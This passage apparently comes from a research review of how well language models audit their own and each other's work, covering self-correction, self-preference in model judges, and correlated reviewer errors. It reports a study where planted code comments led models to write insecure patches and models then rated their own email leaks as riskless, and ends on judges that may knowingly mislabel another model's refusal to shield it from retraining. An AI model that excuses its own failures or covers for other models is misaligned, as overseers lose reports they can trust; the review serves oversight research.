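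In the study, models gained more from revision on types of reasoning problem whose answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Revision brought little or no benefit on film recommendations, which are hard to verify. Haiku did worse after revision at Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, as if it had been asked to change the clue rather than review it. A model that revises almost everything in a self-audit may likewise be responding to the request rather than to errors it has found.

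Revision improved the five models' combined results on every set of tasks, so it is no longer accurate to say that models cannot correct themselves. But a second pass uses more computation, and Stav and colleagues did not test whether using that computation to answer several times and take a majority vote would have improved the results more.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-correction methods with and without outside tools on the CorrectBench benchmark. Without tools, a method called Reflexion lowered average accuracy on school maths problems from 86.5% to 67.6%. With tools, it raised accuracy to 89.9%. But CRITIC, another method that used tools, lowered accuracy by 9 points on the same problems.

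Some methods improved results without tools. Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But the initial score was below the 25% expected from guessing, since GPQA questions normally have four options. This suggests that the prompt or answer format was lowering the models' scores. Kamoi and colleagues warned about this kind of weak starting point. The tests also used only about 100 questions per subject set, and the models are now old.

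CorrectBench also reports the two rates needed to calculate when a loop does more harm than good. On three difficult question sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked its responses by writing and answering verification questions. It corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, the loop would help only if fewer than about 84% of the first answers were right. With RARR, which searches the web for evidence, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, and the threshold rose to about 91%. These thresholds assume that the rates stay the same as accuracy rises, which may be optimistic if the remaining errors are harder to find.

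### Reasoning models check as they go

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check, which makes successful ways of reasoning more likely. Going back to fix a mistake can lead to a right answer, so the model learns to check and correct its work as it works toward an answer.

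Reasoning models largely lack the blind spot Tsui described. Some corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in the user's message. They also leave fewer errors for a separate critique to catch, and Tie and colleagues found that extra rounds gave them only marginal gains.

Reasoning models often check their answers within the chain of thought, but this checking corrects few of them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They marked each point where a model reached a possible answer and compared that answer with the next one. More than 90% of the later answers confirmed the previous one, and for most models under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer was 17% to 48% of the total, but it raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage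 points.

Many first answers were right and needed no correction, so these figures don't measure how often the models catch their own errors. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a check is more likely to find an error. Training other models on examples with more reflection did improve their accuracy, mostly by improving their first answers.

Reasoning models can recover well from an error that someone else has inserted. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' chains of thought. In 55% to 78% of cases on school maths problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through to a wrong conclusion but then gave the right final answer. Further tests made it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers or ignored their reasoning.

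The models rarely recovered in this way from their own errors. When the three models reached a wrong conclusion without interference, their final answer was right only about 7% to 11% of the time. A model often has the knowledge to fix an inserted error because it would not have made that error itself. It made its own errors despite what it knew, and any checks it ran along the way missed the ones left in its finished answer. Those are the errors a reasoning model has to find when it audits its past decisions.

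Training a model to produce correct answers does not necessarily teach it to judge answers well. According to research summarised in *FABSVer*, a 2026 paper on self-verification in mathematics, models trained this way tend to accept their own wrong solutions as correct.

### What an outside check adds

An outside check gives the model information that its answer did not contain. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. A retrieved document can show that a date or quotation is wrong. The result of a test or proof check does not depend on how convincing the model finds its own work.

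Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, give the example of an agent that had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* for all natural numbers. Its first proof looked complete, but the proof checker rejected one line and printed the two expressions that did not match. The agent worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction and replaced the step, and the checker accepted the new version. The agent did not have to do the hardest part of the critique, establishing that there was an error and where, because the error message provided that information.

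Agents do not always choose a check that exposes the problem. Luo and colleagues studied ten models working as agents on 89 computer tasks, with three attempts at each. They recreated each agent's work up to the point where it first had a complete solution, then ran the task's official tests so they could compare the true result with what the agent's own checks had found.

| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Clean checks that were right |
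|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 64% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 52% |

The agents checked their work in more than 99% of cases, so their errors rarely came from forgetting to check. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. A clean check was much weaker evidence, raising the chance that a solution was right from 32% to 52% on average. These rates are approximate because language models classified the outcomes of the checks, and the models made some mistakes in a small comparison with human labels.

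The stronger models in the table caught a smaller share of their errors than Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest, but repaired far more of those they caught. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern in an earlier comparison of three models, where the two weaker ones corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the strongest. The paper suggests that stronger models avoid shallow errors, so the errors they do make are deeper and harder to correct. If so, a model's general ability is a poor guide to what share of its own errors it will catch.

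A check is also less independent when the model writes it. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) examined three coding agents on 240 software projects and found that the agents tended to base a test's expected result on the existing code. If a program takes 1% off large orders when it should take off 10%, a test based on the program's output will treat 1% as correct and pass. The test can catch the error only if its expected result comes from another source, such as the customer's written requirements.

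Writing more tests does not solve this. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a study in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many tests only displayed what the program did, not what it should do, and asking for more tests did not significantly change the results. Retrieved documents can also mislead. Tie and colleagues attributed 22% of the failed corrections they classified to outdated or incorrect evidence.

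### Decisions with nothing to check against

For many past decisions, no test or document can settle whether they were right. A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but not whether "clean up the PR" gave it permission. A reviewer can compare a summary with the original report, but whether the summary left out something important depends on what the reader needed. According to Communications of the ACM, research on self-correction has focused on problems with well-defined answers, and mistakes are hard to define in open-ended conversation. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures when models reflect on their answers to an open-ended task.

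Dividing the decision into parts often helps. If a model advised a tenant to withhold rent, a reviewer can look up whether the law it cited exists and whether the deadline it gave was right. Whether the advice was too risky for that tenant is a matter of judgement, and a model reviewing that question without outside help can rely only on intrinsic self-correction.

Some decisions can be checked against later evidence. A forecast of next year's sales, for example, can be compared with the actual sales once the year is over. Other decisions prevent such evidence from existing. If a model rejects a loan application and the applicant never gets the loan, no repayment record will show whether the rejection was a mistake.

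## Whether a model is lenient toward its own work

A self-audit depends on the model's judgement when no test or document can settle whether a past decision was sound, and that judgement may favour the model. Researchers have studied two forms of this leniency. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output by others. Self-attribution bias is its tendency to judge the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

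A model shows self-preference if, when it reviews two equally flawed summaries, it tends to pass the one it wrote and fail the one by another model. This can happen even when neither summary names its author, because the texts differ. To measure self-attribution bias, a researcher would show the model the same summary twice, once as a document from a user and once as the model's own earlier reply. Moving a review into a fresh context changes who appears to have written the work but not the work itself, so it may remove self-attribution bias without removing self-preference.

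### Passing its own failures

A model that often prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. To rule this out, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked only at outputs that had objectively failed a requirement. They counted how often a judge, meaning a model that grades outputs, wrongly marked the requirement as met. Their measure is

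$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of an unrelated model's failures that it passes}}$$

If a judge's catch rate is $c_{own}$ on its own failures and $c_{other}$ on those of unrelated models, the ratio of its miss rates is $(1-c_{own})/(1-c_{other})$. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is no more lenient toward itself than toward others. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated because they may resemble it.

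One of their tests used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems, and hidden unit tests established what each program got right. The same twelve models then judged, one unit test at a time, whether each program would pass. The results for five of them show how differently judges can behave:

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Overall accuracy |
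|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 22% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6% | 8% | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but also had by far the highest ratio. Its own programs failed only 337 tests, about 6%, and it wrongly judged 128 of those failures as passes. These errors are around 0.2% of the almost 70,000 verdicts it gave on all twelve models' programs, so they hardly affect its overall accuracy.

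The failures GPT-5 misses matter much more to someone relying on it to audit its own work. Before any review, about 5.9% of its results were failures. If it raised few false alarms on its own work, about 2.3% of the results it cleared were still failures. Had it caught its own failures as reliably as it caught those of unrelated models, the figure would have been about 0.1%.

For a self-audit, the share of its own failures that a model passes matters more than the ratio, which can mislead if read alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures as GPT-5, but its ratio was only 1.7 because it also passed many of the other models' failures. Qwen 3 235B passed the fewest of its own failures among these five models, but its overall accuracy was only 65%, which means it rejected a lot of correct work.

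GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot, because a strong programmer's remaining bugs tend to be subtle. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that judges found better models' mistakes harder to assess, so they compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only unit tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Difficulty explains part of the original ratio, but GPT-5 still passed its own failures several times as often as the other model's.

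The effect was much weaker on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow simple instructions such as using no commas. GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its 32 failures, and its ratio of 1.5 was too uncertain to distinguish from 1. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 favored its own answers over other models' answers by more than 4 points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, favored its own by almost 11. The reference for these scores was a majority vote of five models, so the figures show disagreement with other models and may not match doctors' judgments.

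### How much of the preference is uncertainty

A model judging its own work may pass a bad answer because it can't tell that the answer is bad. A model that got a maths problem wrong will probably also struggle to recognise the right solution, and some of its votes for its own answer will be guesses. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICML machine learning conference, uses a control designed to separate such guesses from favouritism.

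They started with pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer, also worse than the alternative, and asked again. The question was as hard as before, but the judge no longer had an answer of its own to favour. If $s(A,B)$ is the probability that the judge votes for *A* over *B*, the self-preference that remains is

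$$s(\text{own bad answer},\ \text{better answer}) - s(\text{other bad answer},\ \text{better answer})$$

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42% of the time, a self-preference of 23 percentage points. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time and for other models' 35.2% of the time, so nearly all of its apparent self-preference came from its difficulty with the questions.

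Across 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. Some models could still show substantial self-preference, because the average combines the relative reductions in measured self-preference for different models and tasks. It includes cases where the judge favoured other models' bad answers, which count as reductions of more than 100%.

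The remaining bias was strongest in larger models. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose on MMLU from 3 percentage points in the smallest model tested to 19 in the largest. Some bias also remained on tests of instruction following, translation and truthful question answering. Most of the models in the study are older and far weaker than today's best, so if bias keeps growing with model size, the average would understate the problem for current models.

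The 89.6% also can't be subtracted from the GPT-5 result on LiveCodeBench, because the ratio already compares how a judge treats its own failures with how it treats others'. Restricting the ratio to tests that both models failed is close to the control that Roytburg and colleagues used. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, one easier to see than the other, so some of the remaining gap may come from difficulty. But only a large difference in difficulty would explain a ratio of 5 or more.

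When a model passes a failure in its own work, the harm to someone relying on the audit is the same whether the model was unsure or favoured its own work. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Switching to a different model of the same ability should help if the first model favours its own work, but may not if it is guessing, in which case the audit needs better evidence or a more capable reviewer.

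### Medical answers and exceptions to the pattern

Newer models show self-preference too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

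All eight models favoured their own work, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

How often a judge picks its own answer would have been a poor measure of bias here, because it also depends on how good the answer is. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them first overall, and it placed them 0.97 places higher than those judges did. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own above only 30.2% of competing answers, yet placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did. Scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the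 other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It may have marked everyone's answers strictly.

These results may reflect shared beliefs more than favouritism. A model that believes a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it when answering and approve of the recommendation when judging. Ansari and colleagues' physician review of the answers is unfinished, so it is also unclear whether the models that wrote the answers or the outside judges ranked them more accurately. Shared beliefs would undermine a self-audit just as favouritism would, because a mistaken belief that caused a failure would also make the reviewer approve it.

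Some models favour their own answers, while others favour those of other models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as roughly equal in quality. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the model picked the same answer both times. As a baseline, they measured how often the model chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three did neither to any clear extent.

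On LiveCodeBench, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its own failures almost twice as often as those of unrelated models. A model can undervalue its good answers and still overlook its bugs, so a judge that seems hard on itself when comparing writing may not be safe to use for finding failures.

### The same action with a different apparent author

In a self-audit, the reviewer often works in the same conversation that produced the decision. Khullar and colleagues studied what this does to its judgement, using ten models and a mixture of coding and computer-use tasks. They compared three ways of asking for a rating:

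- In a fresh context, the user supplies the action and asks the model to rate it.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one of the coding tasks, the models wrote patches, or small changes to existing software, to fix reported bugs. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct, and the software's own tests showed which patches worked.

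The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen broken one, counting a tie as half. A reviewer that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, its AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as an earlier reply and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. This means that GPT-5 rated a broken patch above a working one in about 1 in 100 pairs in a fresh context and about 11 in 100 in the same reply. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

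An AUROC of 0.99 can be consistent with GPT-5's passing 38% of its own failures on LiveCodeBench. The tasks were different, and predicting the result of a single hidden test may be harder than rating a whole patch. AUROC also measures only whether the ratings are in the right order, so a reviewer could order every pair correctly and still approve many broken patches if it set its pass mark too low.

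The effect extended to dangerous actions. Khullar and colleagues planted fake maintainer comments in a project's code with instructions to do something insecure, and kept the patches in which the model obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work. In a simulated office where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

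A developer could easily miss this problem in testing. A convenient test takes a fixed set of past actions, often by other models or people, and inserts them into the conversation as if they were the reviewer's own. But when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches this way, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was usually strongest when the model had really produced the work it was judging. A developer who relied on the convenient test would therefore overestimate how well the model audits itself, and might choose a pass mark that lets through too many failures. In the computer-use tasks, however, some bias appeared even for actions that the model had not generated.

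The conversations in these experiments were short, and most of the tasks were artificial. The study doesn't show how strong the bias is after an agent has worked for hours, or in the newest models. The bias resembles the self-correction blind spot, in which models correct an error in a user's message but not in their own reply. Both suggest that where a text appears in a conversation affects how critically a model treats it.

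### Whether naming the author matters

Simply telling the model that it was the author had little effect in these experiments. In a fresh context, ratings of the same insecure patch usually differed by no more than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to no one.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, appear to contradict this. They asked ten models to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then had the models rate the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the wording of each element was fixed, a judge could not recognise its own writing style. Each model still had characteristic choices, and a simple statistical program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

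Without labels, most models gave their own selections higher average scores. This difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They then labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled as another model's, whichever model had made them. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

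The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Chae and colleagues found a reliable effect of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 7% of the range. This is close to the half a point out of 10, or 5%, that Khullar and colleagues treated as a small difference. The shifts that Khullar and colleagues considered serious were much larger and came from the structure of the conversation. The subject may matter too, since a label can influence an opinion about a story more easily than a judgement about insecure code. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, labelling proposals as the judge's own work raised overall scores by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the scores for feasibility.

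When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell by about 8%. A model's name is a less direct cue than "your own selection", because the judge has to recognize the name as its own. Hiding the author is easy and avoids the effect of labels, but it leaves most self-preference in place.

### What reduces the leniency

A fresh context is the best-supported remedy for self-attribution bias. In the coding experiment, it raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.99. It requires some extra computation because the software can't reuse stored calculations from the original conversation.

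A fresh context does not remove self-preference. The judges in the LiveCodeBench and medical experiments already worked in new conversations, with no indication that any of the work was theirs, so GPT-5's 38% was measured with this precaution in place. Telling the model that someone else did the work does not solve the problem either. The false label might lower its scores, but if it lowers them equally for good and bad work, the model will raise more false alarms without getting better at telling good work from bad.

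Another possibility is to reword the work so that the reviewer does not recognise its own style. Pombal and colleagues asked nine openly available models to identify their own programs. The models were more lenient toward the programs they recognised (a ratio of 1.9) than toward those they did not (0.7). Recognition may not have caused the leniency, since the programs a model recognises may differ in other ways. Roytburg and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on disguising authorship and found that, with their control in place, two of the three models showed no self-preference for the disguise to remove.

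Rewording has other drawbacks in an audit. It can change the meaning of the evidence, and even a faithful rewording doesn't correct the mistaken belief behind a bad decision. If a model recommended the wrong dose of a drug because it believed the dose was right, it will probably still approve of that dose when the recommendation is reworded.

Changing the instructions gives mixed results. Khullar and colleagues found that asking a model to judge "fairly" or "objectively" in a fresh context made little difference. Giving the medical judges a list of criteria also made little difference to their bias, which was 1.22 places with the list and 1.26 without it. But Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference in strongly biased models by an average of 31.5% by making them compare two answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, and taking a majority vote of the five results. This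 method requires a second answer, which an auditor reviewing a single past decision may not have.

Giving a model more time to think does not reliably make it less lenient toward its own work. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias in Claude Sonnet 4. On IFEval, more reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 a more accurate judge, but its self-preference ratio rose from about 1.0 to 1.6, though the estimates are uncertain. Roytburg and colleagues also found that asking judges to reason step by step had inconsistent effects and increased the bias in some Qwen models.

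Panels of judges reduce self-preference more. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five models from different families, including GPT-5. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The accuracy of the panel members mattered more than how many families they came from.

However, a panel can have a lower ratio without catching more failures, because the ratio also falls if the panel passes more of everyone else's failures. Two of the five members, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick, had each passed more than half of unrelated models' failures when judging alone. Before replacing a self-audit with a panel, an auditor should compare the two methods' false alarm rates and their catch rates on the same known failures. A panel can also miss a failure because its members make the same mistake, and adding more members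 may not fix that.

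## Giving the review to a different model

A second model may miss the same failures as the model it reviews. How much it adds depends on how good a reviewer it is and how much the two models' errors overlap. That overlap can be large even between models from different companies, which may have trained on much of the same text.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 decisions were failures. Two reviewers each miss 20% of failures, and a decision counts as flagged if either flags it. One reviewer alone misses 10 failures. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the other misses 20% of those 10, so 2 failures, or 4% of the 50, get past both.

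In practice, some failures are hard for any reviewer to see, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Let *m* be each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same failures. Statisticians calculate *ρ* by taking the share of failures that both reviewers miss, subtracting the *m*² expected by chance and dividing by *m*(1 − *m*). Rearranging gives

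$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho m(1-m)$$

If each reviewer misses 20% of failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same failure 0.04 + 0.096, or 13.6%, of the time. That is about 7 of the 50 failures, compared with 2 if the reviewers were independent. The extra reviewer catches only 32% of what the other missed, compared with 80% for an independent one.

Correlation between the reviewers' errors does reduce false alarms. A reviewer that wrongly flags 2% of the 950 sound decisions flags 19. Two such reviewers together flag about 38 if their false alarms are independent, but about 26 if the correlation is 0.6.

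### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, covering 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

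Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A reviewer from a different company may therefore still miss the same mistakes as the original model.

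In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Accurate models often agree because they are often right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers.

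The overlap is also large among much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.6% of comparisons if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% at this correlation. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

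The correlation among five small, openly available models was only 0.20. Hossain and colleagues could not establish why the stronger models overlap more. Adjusting for how hard the pairs were for the small models made almost no difference.

Some of the overlap may come from faulty answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a test question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. Such faults matter more for accurate models, which make few real errors. If 2% of the labels were wrong, three judges with a measured error rate of 8% could show a correlation of about 0.23 even if their real errors were independent. That would explain part of the 0.56, but explaining all of it would require a much larger share of wrong labels.

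These figures come from questions with fixed answers and from comparisons of responses. The overlap could be higher or lower when models search an agent's transcripts for failures. An auditor can measure that overlap by planting failures in transcripts, giving the same transcripts to both reviewers, and counting how many of the failures both miss.

### Leniency toward related models

A model from the same family as the one under review might share its preferences as well as its errors. Pombal and colleagues found that judges were lenient toward output from models in their own family as well as toward their own, even on tests with objective criteria. In some cases, a judge was more than 50% more likely to mark a failed requirement as met when the output came from itself or its own family.

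As with self-preference, shared mistaken beliefs can produce this leniency without any favouritism. Kim and colleagues found that shared errors led judges to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. The judges underestimated stronger models because they marked a right answer as wrong whenever they would have got the question wrong themselves. An older or cheaper reviewer may therefore wrongly flag errors in a more capable model's best work.

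In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to difficult questions without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes were more like the judge's own tended to get higher scores, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy.

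A shared family name is only a rough guide to this kind of resemblance between models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption images and score one another's captions. Some models favoured captions by others in their family, possibly because they shared components or training data. But DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured captions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and InternVL2.5 favoured one LLaVA model while marking down another.

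Still, a model from a different family is usually the better reviewer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from another family often helped more than checking by one from the same family, and did particularly well compared with self-checking.

### What a panel is worth

If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, statisticians estimate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information with the formula

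$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*. A panel of any size with an average correlation of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to at most two independent judges. The formula describes how much the panel's average verdict would vary, so it doesn't directly predict how often a majority will be right.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one statement follows from another. The nine were equivalent to an estimated 2.2 or so independent judges, and the last four added only 0.2 of that. Hossain and colleagues estimated that a panel of ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Their three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4.

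Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. The best single judge roughly matched the panel's majority vote on one of the three main sets of questions and beat it on the other two, by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. The correct answers were defined as the majority views of 100 people, often on ambiguous sentences, so some of these errors are disagreements with popular opinion.

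An auditor needs cases with known answers to identify the panel's best member and use it alone. Without such cases, a panel at least avoids relying on a single judge that may be unusually poor. Panels also reduce favouritism, since most members don't favour any given model's work. Koyama and colleagues reduced it by combining several models' scores for image captions, and the five-family panel had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench.

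In an audit, dissent may be more useful than the majority verdict. Hossain and colleagues found 319 pairs on which a panel's majority was wrong. For 104 of those pairs, removing one cluster of judges with similar errors corrected the majority, so the outvoted judges had been right. Sending every case that any judge flags to a person would preserve those objections but also produce more false alarms.

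### A different reviewer or a better one

A weak reviewer with unusual blind spots can be more useful than a strong one with familiar ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. When two reviewers have different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share of failures that both miss becomes

$$m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)m_2(1-m_2)}$$

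Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of failures. Adding a second reviewer that misses 50% of all failures, with a correlation of 0.07 between their misses, leaves 11.4% undetected. Adding one that misses only 20%, but with a correlation of 0.6, leaves 13.6%. However, the weaker reviewer may raise many more false alarms, and each takes someone time to check.

Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second set of pairs, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the panel of three scored 68.0%.

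Experiments with code also suggest that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its independence. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two models write programs for 116 problems. A reviewer then read each program without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

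| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty programs and broke 5 of the 83 that worked. GPT-5.5 repaired only 3 of Claude's 10 faulty programs and broke 13 of the 106 that worked. A reviewer that breaks working programs will probably also raise false alarms when asked only for a verdict, even though a verdict leaves the code unchanged.

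Much of the improvement to GPT-5.5's programs came from reviewing them at all, regardless of which model did the review. GPT-5.5's own review produced a net gain of 15 working programs, compared with 21 from Claude's.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured detection more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work, which included code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude in fresh contexts together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining two different models.

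A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude in a fresh context, and a cheaper Google model did no better than Claude. Findings overlapped by 52% between two reviews by the same model and by 37% to 46% between reviews by different models, so changing the model made the findings only somewhat more varied. The exact figures are uncertain because Song's records for the Claude reviews are incomplete. Even the best combination of two reviews missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

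### When a reviewer gives the wrong verdict knowingly

Another model may also recognise a failure and decline to report it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave judge models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others involved mass surveillance. The judges had to label whether the Claude model had followed its operator's instruction, so the correct answer was always "non-compliant". The prompt added that the developer would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

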